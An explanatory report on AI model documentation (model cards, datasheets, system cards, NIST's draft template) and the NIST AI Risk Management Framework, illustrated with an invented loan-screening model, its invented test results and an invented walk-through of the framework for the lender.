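# Model documentation and organisational AI risk frameworks as tools for transparency

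## What is documented, for whom, and what transparency means

Model documentation is a written account of a machine-learning model's purpose, data and test results, and of the uses its developers consider unsuitable. The best-known form is the model card, a short structured document stating a model's intended use, test results and limits. A risk framework is a set of outcomes and procedures that a whole organisation uses to find, measure and act on the risks of its AI. A prominent example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), or AI RMF, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for voluntary use. Supporters recommend both instruments as tools for transparency. How much transparency they provide depends a good deal on who is reading and what that reader needs to know.

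A hypothetical lender uses a model to screen loan applications. The lender trained the model on its own past loans. For each new application, the model uses data such as income, existing debts and missed payments to estimate the probability that the borrower will default. Software then approves applications with estimates below a threshold of 8 percent, sends those just above it to a loan officer, and refuses the rest.

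The model is the trained component that turns inputs into an output such as a score or a text. The AI system is the model together with the software, thresholds, data feeds and human steps around it. A developer builds a model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The lender is both, but a second bank that buys the finished model is only a deployer. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone an organisation uses an AI system to help make a decision about.

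Official definitions of a model differ. The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) counts only the architecture and parameters as the model, so the 8 percent threshold falls outside it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, uses a wider definition. It covers any complex quantitative "method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, but excludes fixed rules with no such theory behind them. If the lender's software rejects every applicant with less than a year at their current address, and nobody derived that rule from statistics, an applicant rejected under it might not find the rule in any model's documentation.

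### Four readers

The lender's managers want to know whether the model still works and who is responsible for it. The Federal Reserve guidance is a reasonable guide to the records they need: an inventory of models in use or under development, a validation, normally done before first use, regular comparisons of predictions with what borrowers did, and the names of the people responsible at each stage. The agencies also look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force a change. How much of this is worth doing depends on the model's purpose and how heavily the bank relies on its output to make decisions. A model that screens every loan application would presumably warrant a lot of it on both counts.

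The second bank's customers may be younger than the original lender's, with shorter credit histories, so a good average result on the original lender's borrowers is little evidence of how the model will perform on them. The bank needs to know where the training data came from. It also needs disaggregated evaluation, which gives test results for separate groups or conditions as well as one overall figure. The agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, but they still regard validation of a bought model as an important part of the buyer's risk management.

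A regulator cares more about whether a lender knows where its risks lie and has acted on them than about any single model. In autumn 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework to assess this. OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses that examiners may look at, and sets out sixteen components, from permitted use and data governance to documentation and internal audit. It applies mainly to generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or take actions), so a conventional scoring model stays under the April guidance. The bulletin announcing that guidance, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

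The refused applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down. She may also want to check that the lender had her facts right and learn what she could change before applying again. NIST used almost the same example when it presented draft principles for explainable AI in 2020. It said that an account of a system's reasoning might help a software designer improve the system, while a credit applicant would want to understand a refusal or, after an approval, how to keep a good credit rating. Hers is the only one of the four inquiries that concerns a single case, since the managers, the buyer and the examiner want to know how the model or the organisation performs over many cases.

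### Records of a model, of an organisation and of a decision

Documents about a model include the model card, the datasheet and the system card. A datasheet covers a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses. A system card, which is longer than a model card, reports on tests, risks and safeguards, and an AI company publishes it with a model release. A model card contains the same information for every applicant.

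Risk management records concern the organisation. They include the model inventory, validation reports, approvals, and notes on which risks the lender accepted and who accepted them. Much of this material stays inside the organisation.

A decision record holds the inputs, model version, output, threshold and human actions for one decision. For the refused applicant, it might show that version 3 of the model scored her application at 11 percent on 4 March, that the threshold was 8 percent, and that no loan officer saw the file.

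These records are easy to confuse, partly because the word "explanation" can cover all of them. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. In a loan application, the output is the approval or denial, and the process includes the system's design, workflow and documentation. Under this broad definition, a lender that publishes a thorough model card has explained its process, but a refused applicant has learned nothing about her refusal. She wants an individual explanation, which is an account of why the system gave this output for this person.

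Documentation is also thinnest for the whole system, which determines much of what happens to an applicant. Amironesei and Dunietz confine their templates to datasets and models because NIST considers the documentation of entire AI systems less mature. They also report finding no principled way to include some surrounding components while leaving out others. If the lender lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 percent, it could refuse many more people, yet everything written about the model's architecture and training would still be correct.

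Model cards partly close this gap. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* and asked developers to state which decision thresholds they used and why. But the second bank can choose a different threshold from the developer's, and the card it received will not record that choice.

### What transparency covers

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, treats transparency as a matter of how much information people can get about an AI system they interact with, and about what it produces, even if they do not realise they are dealing with one. This information can range from design decisions and training data to who made deployment decisions and when.

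NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. Transparency can show "what happened" in a system. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying the system's operation and can show "how" it made a decision. Interpretability concerns the meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose and can show "why" the system made the decision and what that means to the user.

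In the loan case, the decision record lists what happened. An explanation of how it happened would describe the way the model combined the applicant's income, debts and payment history into a risk estimate of 11 percent. An explanation of why might be that two missed payments last year pushed the estimate past the lender's limit, which is set to contain losses. Although "how" and "why" overlap in ordinary speech, and to some extent in NIST's definitions, the distinction is useful because the answers suit different people. An engineer might be satisfied with a full list of the model's coefficients, but most applicants would learn very little from it.

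A document about a model can be expected to answer the first question best, by reporting what data the developers used, what tests they ran and what failures they found, though only for the model as a whole. It usually answers the second with a general description. The template of Mitchell and colleagues has room for the type of model, the training algorithm and the features. If the model is a simple points table that the lender publishes in full, an applicant could work out her own score from it, but she could not do this for a large neural network. On the third question, a card can give the model's purpose and intended users, which are background to a reason but not the reason itself. To answer the question for her own case, somebody has to consult the decision record and, with most models, analyse how the model behaves on her inputs.

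A card might help her indirectly. Mitchell and colleagues count "impacted individuals" among a card's intended readers and suggest that they could use it to pursue remedies. One of their two sample cards describes a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, and lists fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals as uses the classifier is not meant for. A commenter whom a website banned because of that score alone could cite those limits without knowing how the classifier reached the score. Likewise, if the lender's card showed that the model wrongly predicts default far more often for people under 25, a refused 23-year-old would have grounds to ask for a second look, though she would still not know whether her refusal was one of those errors.

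Mitchell and colleagues name seven groups of readers, from machine-learning practitioners to policymakers, and it is doubtful that one document can serve them all. In its 2022 *Model Card Guidebook*, Hugging Face, which hosts a large platform for sharing models, also hopes for a single document accessible to developers, students, policymakers and people affected by models, though it concedes that this is difficult. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The concern seems well founded, since the core of a model card is a set of error rates with confidence intervals.

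NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that these properties are hard to check in an opaque one. Phillips and colleagues similarly distinguish decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgment was correct, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly describes how the system reached that judgment. A lender could refuse a borrower who would have defaulted but give her a false reason, or refuse a sound borrower and describe the calculation accurately. Phillips and colleagues also observe that an accurate explanation may be too detailed for its audience, and a simple one may leave out much of what the system did.

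### Where the instruments came from

The datasheet came first, in March 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. It proposed that dataset creators answer a list of questions about why and how they made a dataset. The datasheet was meant mainly for these creators and for the people who use their datasets. Much of the benefit to creators was expected to come from answering the questions, since people who have to write down how they collected their data may decide to collect it differently. The paper therefore opposes automating the process. It also makes clear that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

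Model cards followed in October 2018 as a companion document for trained models. They were motivated partly by serious errors that had surfaced only after release, when the people harmed reported them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked that a card of one or two pages include results for each group and for combinations of groups. They admitted that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and that standards strict enough to prevent misleading cards seemed unlikely in the near term, and they wanted outside audits to accompany the cards.

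Both ideas spread quickly, at least in the research literature. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports that each proposal has more than 2,000 citations and that model cards have been adopted on Hugging Face.

Banking had frameworks for whole organisations before AI in general did. The OCC issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and joined the Federal Reserve in broader guidance on model risk in 2011. Guidance issued in April 2026 replaced both. The main US step for AI across all sectors was the AI RMF, which NIST published in January 2023 under a mandate from a 2020 act of Congress. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is now revising it. A White House plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is also trying to turn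 dataset and model documentation into an international standard, using templates that Amironesei and Dunietz drafted in July 2026. Like the AI RMF, the standard would be voluntary.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these instruments with several methods, which support different kinds of claims. Counts of published documents, such as the analysis of some 32,000 model cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), can show which topics developers write about and which they leave blank, but not whether the text is true or whether anyone acted on it. Compliance checks compare what organisations published with what a law required. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they do, which may be more orderly than what they actually do. Experiments can isolate effects on writers or readers. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), for example, studies the effect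 of nudging developers to document their models. Experiments on readers compare decisions made with and without a document, usually in an artificial setting. Case studies can compare what a developer wrote with what outsiders later found, though a few well-known failures are a poor guide to how often documentation misleads. None of these methods can settle whether a description of a model can explain a decision about one person, which requires formal argument and a reading of the law.

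## What a model card contains

### The nine sections of the original template

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine sections and expected developers to adapt them to the model and the card's readers. The early sections mostly help readers interpret the test results that follow.

The *Model details* section lists the developer, date, version, model type, licence and a contact address. Readers can use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest, and the date to infer which techniques and data the developer had available. The version number lets users match a known bug to the right release. Mitchell and colleagues did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques in this section.

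*Intended use* covers the tasks and users the developer had in mind, along with uses that are out of scope. The out-of-scope entry is modelled on warning labels on food and toys, and can be as specific as a warning against using the model on texts below a certain length. One of the paper's two sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, lists emotion detection as out of scope because the people who labelled the training photographs recorded how faces looked, not what anyone felt. A company looking for software to monitor its customers' moods could therefore reject this model before reading its test results.

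*Factors* are things that might affect how well a model performs. They include characteristics of people, such as age or skin type, instruments, such as the camera, and the environment, such as poor light. The developer lists the factors likely to matter and those actually tested, and explains any difference. For the smile detector, race and skin type appear only among the factors likely to matter, because the test photographs had no labels for them. A buyer can therefore tell that a good overall result doesn't show how well the detector works on darker-skinned faces.

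*Metrics* gives the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, any decision threshold, and the method for estimating uncertainty. The reasons matter because people on different sides of a decision care about different errors. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the operator wants few missed targets and the people being watched want few false alarms. In lending, the lender loses money when it approves someone who defaults, while a sound borrower loses out when refused a loan. The paper recommends reporting every basic type of error and stating which ones the developer prioritised. It also suggests adding a slider to digital cards to show how the results change with the threshold. A bank that bought the model and set its own threshold could then at least look up the matching error rates.

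*Evaluation data* names the test datasets and explains why the developer chose them and how it prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues prefer public datasets, which let outsiders repeat the test, and want difficult cases as well as typical ones. *Training data* should ideally contain the same detail. If the data are confidential, the developer should at least give the distribution of groups within them. Readers may still get little detail. In the other sample card, for the toxicity classifier, this section states only that the training data are proprietary and include comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, which crowdworkers labelled as toxic or not.

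*Quantitative analyses* holds the results themselves, for each factor separately and for combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible.

The last two sections are mostly prose. Under *ethical considerations*, developers say whether the model uses sensitive data, whether it could affect someone's health or safety, what harms they foresee and what they did to reduce them. If they could not determine the likely harms, they should say that they considered the question and do not know. *Caveats and recommendations* covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or further tests that seem worthwhile given the results. An outsider can verify little of this, so these sections probably depend more than the others on the developer's honesty.

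### Results by group

Mitchell and colleagues make disaggregated evaluation central to the card because an average can hide a serious failure. They cite older examples from car safety and medicine. Car safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials that enrolled only men led to overdosing in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results by age, race and gender.

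In the sample cards, the smile detector was wrong much more often when it labelled an older man as smiling than when it labelled someone from another group as smiling. It also missed more real smiles among men as a whole. The first version of the toxicity classifier performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5, after work to reduce the bias, gave more even results. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a reason to update the card with every release. They also suggest that routine model cards might help developers find such problems earlier. That is plausible, but only if the developers think to test those words.

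A model card needs separate results for combinations of groups. The paper illustrates this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges reasoned that General Motors could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white, and the Black factory workers were all men.

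All of this requires test data with group labels, which can be hard to obtain. Race and gender are sensitive, and it is not always clear how, or whether, a dataset should record them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend labels that people chose for themselves, or else labels clearly marked as someone else's perception. Results for very small groups might also expose individuals in the test data. Mitchell and colleagues leave this problem to future work on privacy techniques.

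### An invented card for a lending model

The following card is invented. It describes the hypothetical lender's model and follows the nine sections of the original template.

| Section | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3, built by the lender. Estimates the probability of default from data such as income, existing debts and missed payments. |
| Intended use | Screening applications for the lender's personal loans. Out of scope: mortgages, business loans, and other lenders' customers without a new test. |
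| Factors | Tested: groups A and B. Relevant but untested: age and length of credit history. |
| Metrics | Accuracy, wrongful refusals, wrongful approvals and approvals. Threshold: an estimated default risk of 8 percent, which the lender chose to contain losses. |
| Evaluation data | 1,000 past applicants who received loans and whose repayment records are complete. |
| Training data | The lender's earlier loans, none of them in the test data. |
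| Quantitative analyses | Results by group, in the table below. |
| Ethical considerations | A wrongful refusal denies credit to someone who would have repaid. |
| Caveats | No repayment records exist for people the lender refused. The test counts every estimate of 8 percent or more as a refusal and ignores review by loan officers. |

| Invented test results | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
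| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| Defaulted | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Repayers wrongly refused | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Defaulters wrongly approved | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrongful refusals among repayers | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Wrongful approvals among defaulters | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Approvals | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In group A, the model approves 444 of the 480 repayers and refuses 96 of the 120 defaulters, so 540 of its 600 decisions are correct, or 90 percent. It wrongly refuses 36 of the 480 repayers, or 7.5 percent, and wrongly approves 24 of the 120 defaulters, or 20 percent. In total, it approves 468 of the 600 applicants, or 78 percent. In group B, it makes 360 correct decisions out of 400 and approves 312 applicants, and all four percentages are the same as in group A.

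Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of this model, because a lender that approved everyone would be right 80 percent of the time. The two error rates are more informative. Both are equal across groups here, so the model satisfies a definition of fairness called equality of odds. Approval rates are equal too, but only because 20 percent of each group defaulted. If 40 percent of group B had defaulted and the error rates had stayed the same, the model would have approved only 63.5 percent of that group. Readers who wanted equal error rates would then disagree with those who wanted equal approval rates about whether the model was fair.

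The overall column could stay the same while one group fared much worse. If 12 of the 60 wrongful refusals fell on repayers in group A and 48 on repayers in group B, overall accuracy would still be 90 percent and the overall rate of wrongful refusals would still be 7.5 percent. But the rate would be 2.5 percent in group A and 15 percent in group B.

Separate results for groups A and B can still hide differences within each group. Suppose half the repayers in each group are under 40. In group B, the model might wrongly refuse 24 of the 160 younger repayers and none of the 160 older ones. In group A, it might wrongly refuse 6 of the 240 younger repayers and 30 of the 240 older ones. The rate of wrongful refusal would be 7.5 percent in each group and in each age band, but 15 percent for younger repayers in group B. The lender would discover this only by testing group and age together.

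Finer divisions, however, make the results less certain because they leave fewer people in each cell. Even without dividing by age, group B has only 80 defaulters, and a 95 percent confidence interval for its rate of wrongful approvals runs from about 11 to 29 percent. The two groups' true rates could therefore differ considerably, even though both measured rates are 20 percent.

### Datasheets and system cards

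A datasheet describes a dataset in detail that a model card of one or two pages has little room for. The format that Gebru and colleagues proposed has more than fifty questions, by the count of *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of them, including who funded the dataset, whether it is complete or a sample, and whether data about people came from those people or from third parties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the datasheet also explain how the creators filled in missing values, so that the next user does not have to work it out. In the invented lender's case, a datasheet might explain whether a blank under "missed payments" means that the borrower missed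 none or that the answer is unknown. The main drawback of datasheets is the labour they require. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets, among them German Credit, but uses a much shorter "data brief" to cover more datasets because full datasheets would take too many resources.

System cards usually describe large general-purpose models. The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026), an article on a website critical of AI, lists the usual contents as capability and safety tests, risk classifications and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. One of its examples is OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which reports more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside experts. Its criticisms are that companies choose what to include, usually omit the training data and face no independent audit. A system card does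 not describe the system that a particular deployer builds, so a bank that used GPT-5 to help assess loan applications would still need to test its own data feeds, thresholds and staff procedures.

### NIST's draft template

Neither format is standardised, so two developers can both publish a "model card" with very different contents. NIST hopes to change this with NIST AI 300-1, guidance that Amironesei and Dunietz drafted in July 2026. The draft has an eight-field base template for models, and an annex with a "default profile" that divides the fields into subfields and makes some of them more demanding.

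| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
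| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

"Recommended" means that an organisation should normally fill in the field but can claim conformity without doing so. Under the default profile, every model document must identify the model, describe it briefly and include the document's own version identifier. Other requirements apply only in some circumstances. For example, the document must give a retirement date if the developer has planned one. The invented lender could therefore meet the standard without publishing any test results.

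The profile recommends reporting evaluation results, but performance by group falls under an optional subfield. Confidence intervals and out-of-scope uses are also optional. This is much weaker than the original model card, whose main purpose was to get developers to publish results by group.

Amironesei and Dunietz kept the requirements light because they want one template to work for every kind of model and organisation, but they allowed for stricter versions. Anyone may write a profile for a particular field that makes optional entries mandatory. A profile for consumer lending, for instance, could require error rates by group. Certification schemes could also require entries that the standard only recommends. An organisation that claims conformity must say whether it means the base template or a specific profile, though that will help only readers who know how the two differ.

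The draft is stricter about datasets. Its default dataset profile requires information on what a dataset contains and how its creators built it. It also requires validation results if the dataset has a defined purpose, and disclosure of any personal information that the creators know it contains. The draft requires a risk analysis if the dataset, or a similar one, has caused publicly documented harm, but only recommends one for a model with the same history, and it does not explain the difference.

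In other respects the draft goes further than Mitchell and colleagues did. Its maintenance field covers monitoring methods, incident reports, a change log and plans for retiring the model, so organisations could use the document to track a model after its release. The evaluation field has an optional entry for tests by outside parties. The profile also recommends that organisations explain how they checked the document's accuracy, which might include who reviewed it and when. This partly addresses the concern that a card is only as reliable as its writer, although the reviewer may well work for the same company.

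### Trade-offs in public documentation

Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to make documents correct, informative, easy to understand and up to date, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. The most difficult conflict is between informativeness and what they call judiciousness, which means leaving out material that is irrelevant or unsuitable for publication. A buyer assessing a model that processes personal information might benefit from extensive detail about the training data, but some of that detail could expose the people in it. Test results can help attackers as well as legitimate users. In the draft, they tell organisations to leave private and proprietary information out of public documents and to expect their internal records to be more thorough.

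Longer documents are also harder to understand, cost more to produce and go out of date sooner. Organisations can write separate versions for different audiences, but then have more documents to maintain. Documenting a model throughout development tends to give better results than doing it all at the end, but it takes more staff time and complicates the work. The draft leaves each organisation to settle these conflicts according to its own objectives. The lender therefore decides how much weight to give the refused applicant's interests. A lender that takes them into account might include a contact for complaints, which Amironesei and Dunietz say is important for some readers.

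Industry groups had pressed for this kind of discretion. NIST published an outline of the guidance in September 2025 and invited comments. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked for several tiers of documentation and for protection of sensitive proprietary information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended NIST's commitment to science-based standards.

### Why whole systems are missing

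NIST originally considered including documentation of whole AI systems, but its *Extended Outline* (2025) proposes to leave it out, while reporting substantial interest in the idea. Developers would have to describe how several models interact, how the surrounding software constrains them, and how goals vary between uses. Researchers have also studied system documentation less than dataset and model documentation. The outline calls it "a natural future extension" once practice has matured.

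The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, objected that many of the most significant risks arise from the way components interact, according to CADE's summary of its submission, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT had identified multiple research frameworks for documenting systems, and it asked NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to making it a focus of future work.

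The July 2026 draft still excludes system documentation, which Amironesei and Dunietz leave to future work without a timetable. To show how hard it is to separate a model from a system, they note that developers often ship a language model with a filter that checks its output before users see it. They ask reviewers how the scope could expand without covering everything.

CDT and NIST may both be right, since there can be several research proposals but too little settled practice to support a standard. But the exclusion matters to a reader of the invented card, because all of the card's error rates depend on the 8 percent threshold. The lender could mention the threshold when it describes its evaluation method, but the template has no field for the threshold or for the loan officer's role.

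The default profile better reflects CDT's narrower requests, though these may not have prompted the changes. CDT had asked NIST to distinguish between datasets for different stages of training and to cover robustness both as resistance to deliberate attack and as steady performance under changed conditions. The profile has subfields for both requests. CDT had also objected to the minimal treatment of governance, which is now one of the eight main fields. It also wanted developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, which can make results look better than they are, but the profile has no separate entry for this.

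NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final", but does not appear to have published it by early December. The finished text will go to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work, as a proposal for a joint ISO and IEC standard. NIST will then be only one participant, so the committees could still require results by group or weaken the template further.

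## What the NIST AI Risk Management Framework asks of an organisation

The AI RMF covers much of what NIST's draft template for models leaves out. It applies to whole AI systems, so its scope includes the lender's 8 percent threshold, the loan officers and the managers responsible for both. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as suitable for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI. Because the framework is so broad, most of it is rather abstract, and organisations have to work out the details themselves.

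### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve and divides them into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. Map establishes what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found, including deciding whether to use the system at all.

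The functions contain 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories. Govern 2, for example, covers accountability. Its first subcategory, Govern 2.1, states that roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk "are documented and are clear" to people throughout the organisation. Like most subcategories, it describes a desired outcome and leaves the method open. It does not specify whether an organisation chart would be enough, or how to check that the roles were clear.

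NIST expects most organisations to set up Govern first, then move to Map, then to Measure or Manage. Map should give the organisation enough information to make an initial decision about whether to build or deploy the system. The organisation then repeats the work as the system and its surroundings change. Govern applies to everything the organisation does with AI, while the other three functions can apply to a single system.

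### One pass for the lender

The hypothetical lender is about to start using version 3 of its model and decides to work through the framework. The records below are invented.

The lender starts with its inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6). NIST's *Govern*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, describes an inventory as an organised database that may hold documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of the people responsible. Staff should be able to look up when a particular model was last updated, or how many people the models affect in total. The lender's entry gives the version number, the owner, the date of the last update and the number of applications per year. The rule that rejects applicants with less than a year at their current address would probably appear only in an entry for the whole loan-screening system, not in one for the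 model alone.

The organisation next records who holds each role (Govern 2.1). The head of consumer lending owns the system, a data science team builds the model, a validation team tests it, and loan officers decide the cases just above the threshold. The Playbook suggests separating testers from developers. It notes that in some organisations testers report through the risk management function or directly to executives, which makes it harder for a project team to ignore them.

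For Map 1.1, the lender writes a statement of purpose. Part of it could come straight from the intended-use section of a model card: the system screens applications for personal loans, not mortgages or business loans. But NIST also wants the organisation to consider the laws and norms that apply, what users expect, the possible effects on individuals and communities, and the assumptions behind all this. Under Map 1.5, the lender also records its risk tolerance. It will not accept a model that wrongly refuses more than 10 percent of repayers in any group it tests.

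Under Map 2.2, an organisation should record the system's knowledge limits and how people may use and oversee its output. The lender notes that the model was trained only on data from people who had received loans, so its estimates may be less reliable for the kinds of applicant the lender used to refuse. It also records that estimates between 8 and 10 percent go to a loan officer, who sees the full application and can approve it. This record should contain enough information to help the people who act on the output, here mainly the loan officers, and is probably the most useful document in the set for them.

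The validation team then records its test data, metrics and tools (Measure 2.1). In this example, the test data are the 1,000 past applicants and the metrics are the error rates on the invented model card. The results for groups A and B belong under Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias. Under Measure 1.1, the organisation should also document the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The lender should therefore record that it has not tested its model by age or by length of credit history.

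Under Measure 2.9, an organisation should explain, validate and document its model. The lender's record describes how income, existing debts and missed payments affect estimates in general, and might report that missed payments have the largest influence across all applicants. NIST says the purpose of this work is to inform "responsible use and governance". A record that does this would help the validation team notice if the model relied heavily on something irrelevant, but it would not explain why version 3 gave the refused applicant an estimate of 11 percent.

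Finally, the lender has to decide whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead (Manage 1). It also has to rank the risks, choose whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one, and document the residual risks, meaning those it has not mitigated. The lender accepts that it will wrongly refuse about 7.5 percent of repayers, which is within its tolerance, and plans to run a test within six months to reduce the uncertainty about younger applicants.

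The lender could rank the risks by multiplying each event's estimated impact by its likelihood, a method NIST calls typical. On scales of 1 to 5, it might rate a leak of every applicant's file 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and a brief delay in processing 1 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The product is 5 in both cases, although few managers would consider the two risks equally serious. The ratings also depend on the organisation's own judgment, so the result can look more precise than it is. NIST also allows qualitative scales, such as red, amber and green.

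### How much organisations have to document

Of the 72 subcategories in the Core, 37 explicitly call for the organisation to document something.

| Function | Subcategories | Call for documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 3 | 16% |
| Map | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Measure | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| Manage | 13 | 4 | 31% |
| All | 72 | 37 | 51% |

The total depends somewhat on how one counts. The 37 exclude Govern 1.6 because its text never mentions documentation, although the inventory it calls for is a record. The heading of Manage 2 calls for documented strategies, but none of its four subcategories repeats this. A looser count would be higher, particularly for Govern, where many subcategories call for policies that an organisation would normally write down.

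Map and Measure, which cover analysis and testing, account for 30 of the 37. Most subcategories in Manage, where the organisation acts on what it has learned, do not mention documentation, including Manage 1.1, the decision to proceed. The lender could therefore keep thorough records of its model's purpose, limits and error rates, and still have no record of who approved the system or why they thought the results were good enough. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for such decisions but does not call for a record either. A well-run lender would presumably minute the meeting anyway, and following Manage 1.3 and 1.4 would leave some trace of the decision, since they cover planned responses and residual risks.

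No subcategory calls for a decision record. Under the framework, the lender would record a refusal only if someone identified it as an incident or error, which Manage 4.3 covers.

### Who outside the organisation sees the records

The Core rarely specifies an outside reader for any of this. Govern 4.2 calls for teams to document the risks and potential impacts of their AI and "communicate about the impacts more broadly", but does not specify how broadly. Manage 4.3 is clearer, calling for organisations to communicate incidents and errors to relevant AI actors, "including affected communities". The last phrase is important because NIST uses the OECD's definition of AI actors, which would not ordinarily include a loan applicant. It covers only those who play an active role in a system's life cycle, such as developers and operators.

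Several other parts of the framework call for organisations to gather information from outsiders. Govern 5.1 covers collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system. Measure 3.3 calls for ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. This would help the refused applicant by letting her contest the decision. But Measure 3.3 does not entitle her to see the data the lender used or its reasons, and without them she may have little to put in an appeal.

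Under Manage 1.4, the developer should document residual risks to people who use a system and to organisations that acquire it from the developer. The subcategory does not mention telling either group about these risks. If the lender sold its model to the second bank, it could meet the outcome with an internal memo warning that the model might perform badly on customers with short credit histories.

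The Playbook goes a little further. Its suggested actions for Govern 1.4 include policies on publicly disclosing the organisation's use of AI, as well as its impact assessments, audits, model documentation and test results. For Govern 3.2, it suggests documenting what information about a system's design, operation and limitations is accessible to consumers, regulators and the people the system affects. Both suggestions are useful prompts, but an organisation could follow the first literally by adopting a policy of disclosing nothing, and the second by recording that no information is accessible.

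This arrangement is defensible because staff may write more frankly about a model's weaknesses if they know the document will stay inside the company, and the records still exist if a court or regulator later demands them. NIST lists the main benefits of documentation as greater transparency, better human review and more accountability within the teams that work on AI, and the last two do not require an outside reader. But for the applicant, the framework contributes to transparency mostly indirectly, by making it more likely that someone at the lender could answer her questions.

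### What it means to follow the framework

NIST says the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and that organisations need not carry them out in a fixed order. An organisation may apply all of the categories and subcategories or only some of them.

NIST sets no minimum and runs no certification scheme, so a lender that keeps an inventory, assigns roles and ignores everything else could truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF, as could a lender with a record for each of the 72 subcategories. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of three governance instruments, classes alignment with the framework as "self-attested".

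Even complete coverage would not guarantee any particular level of performance, because organisations set their own limits. Under Measure 2.6, which mainly concerns safety, a system's residual risk should stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation itself sets under Map 1.5. The lender chose a limit of 10 percent for wrongful refusals. If the second bank chose 25 percent, it could follow the framework just as closely and refuse far more people who would have repaid.

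This flexibility is reasonable. A spam filter does not need the same paperwork as a loan-screening system, and a firm with five employees cannot staff a separate validation team. NIST points out that every organisation has finite resources for managing risk and should direct them to the most important problems. But because the framework is so flexible, a buyer or regulator learns very little when an organisation says only that it follows the AI RMF. They would learn much more from a list of the subcategories the organisation applied, the systems it applied them to, the records it can produce and the people who checked them.

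### The Playbook and the profiles

The Playbook gives practical advice on achieving the framework's outcomes. For each subcategory, it provides background, suggested actions, questions that an organisation can answer in its documentation, and further reading. Like the framework, it is voluntary, and organisations can use whichever parts they find useful.

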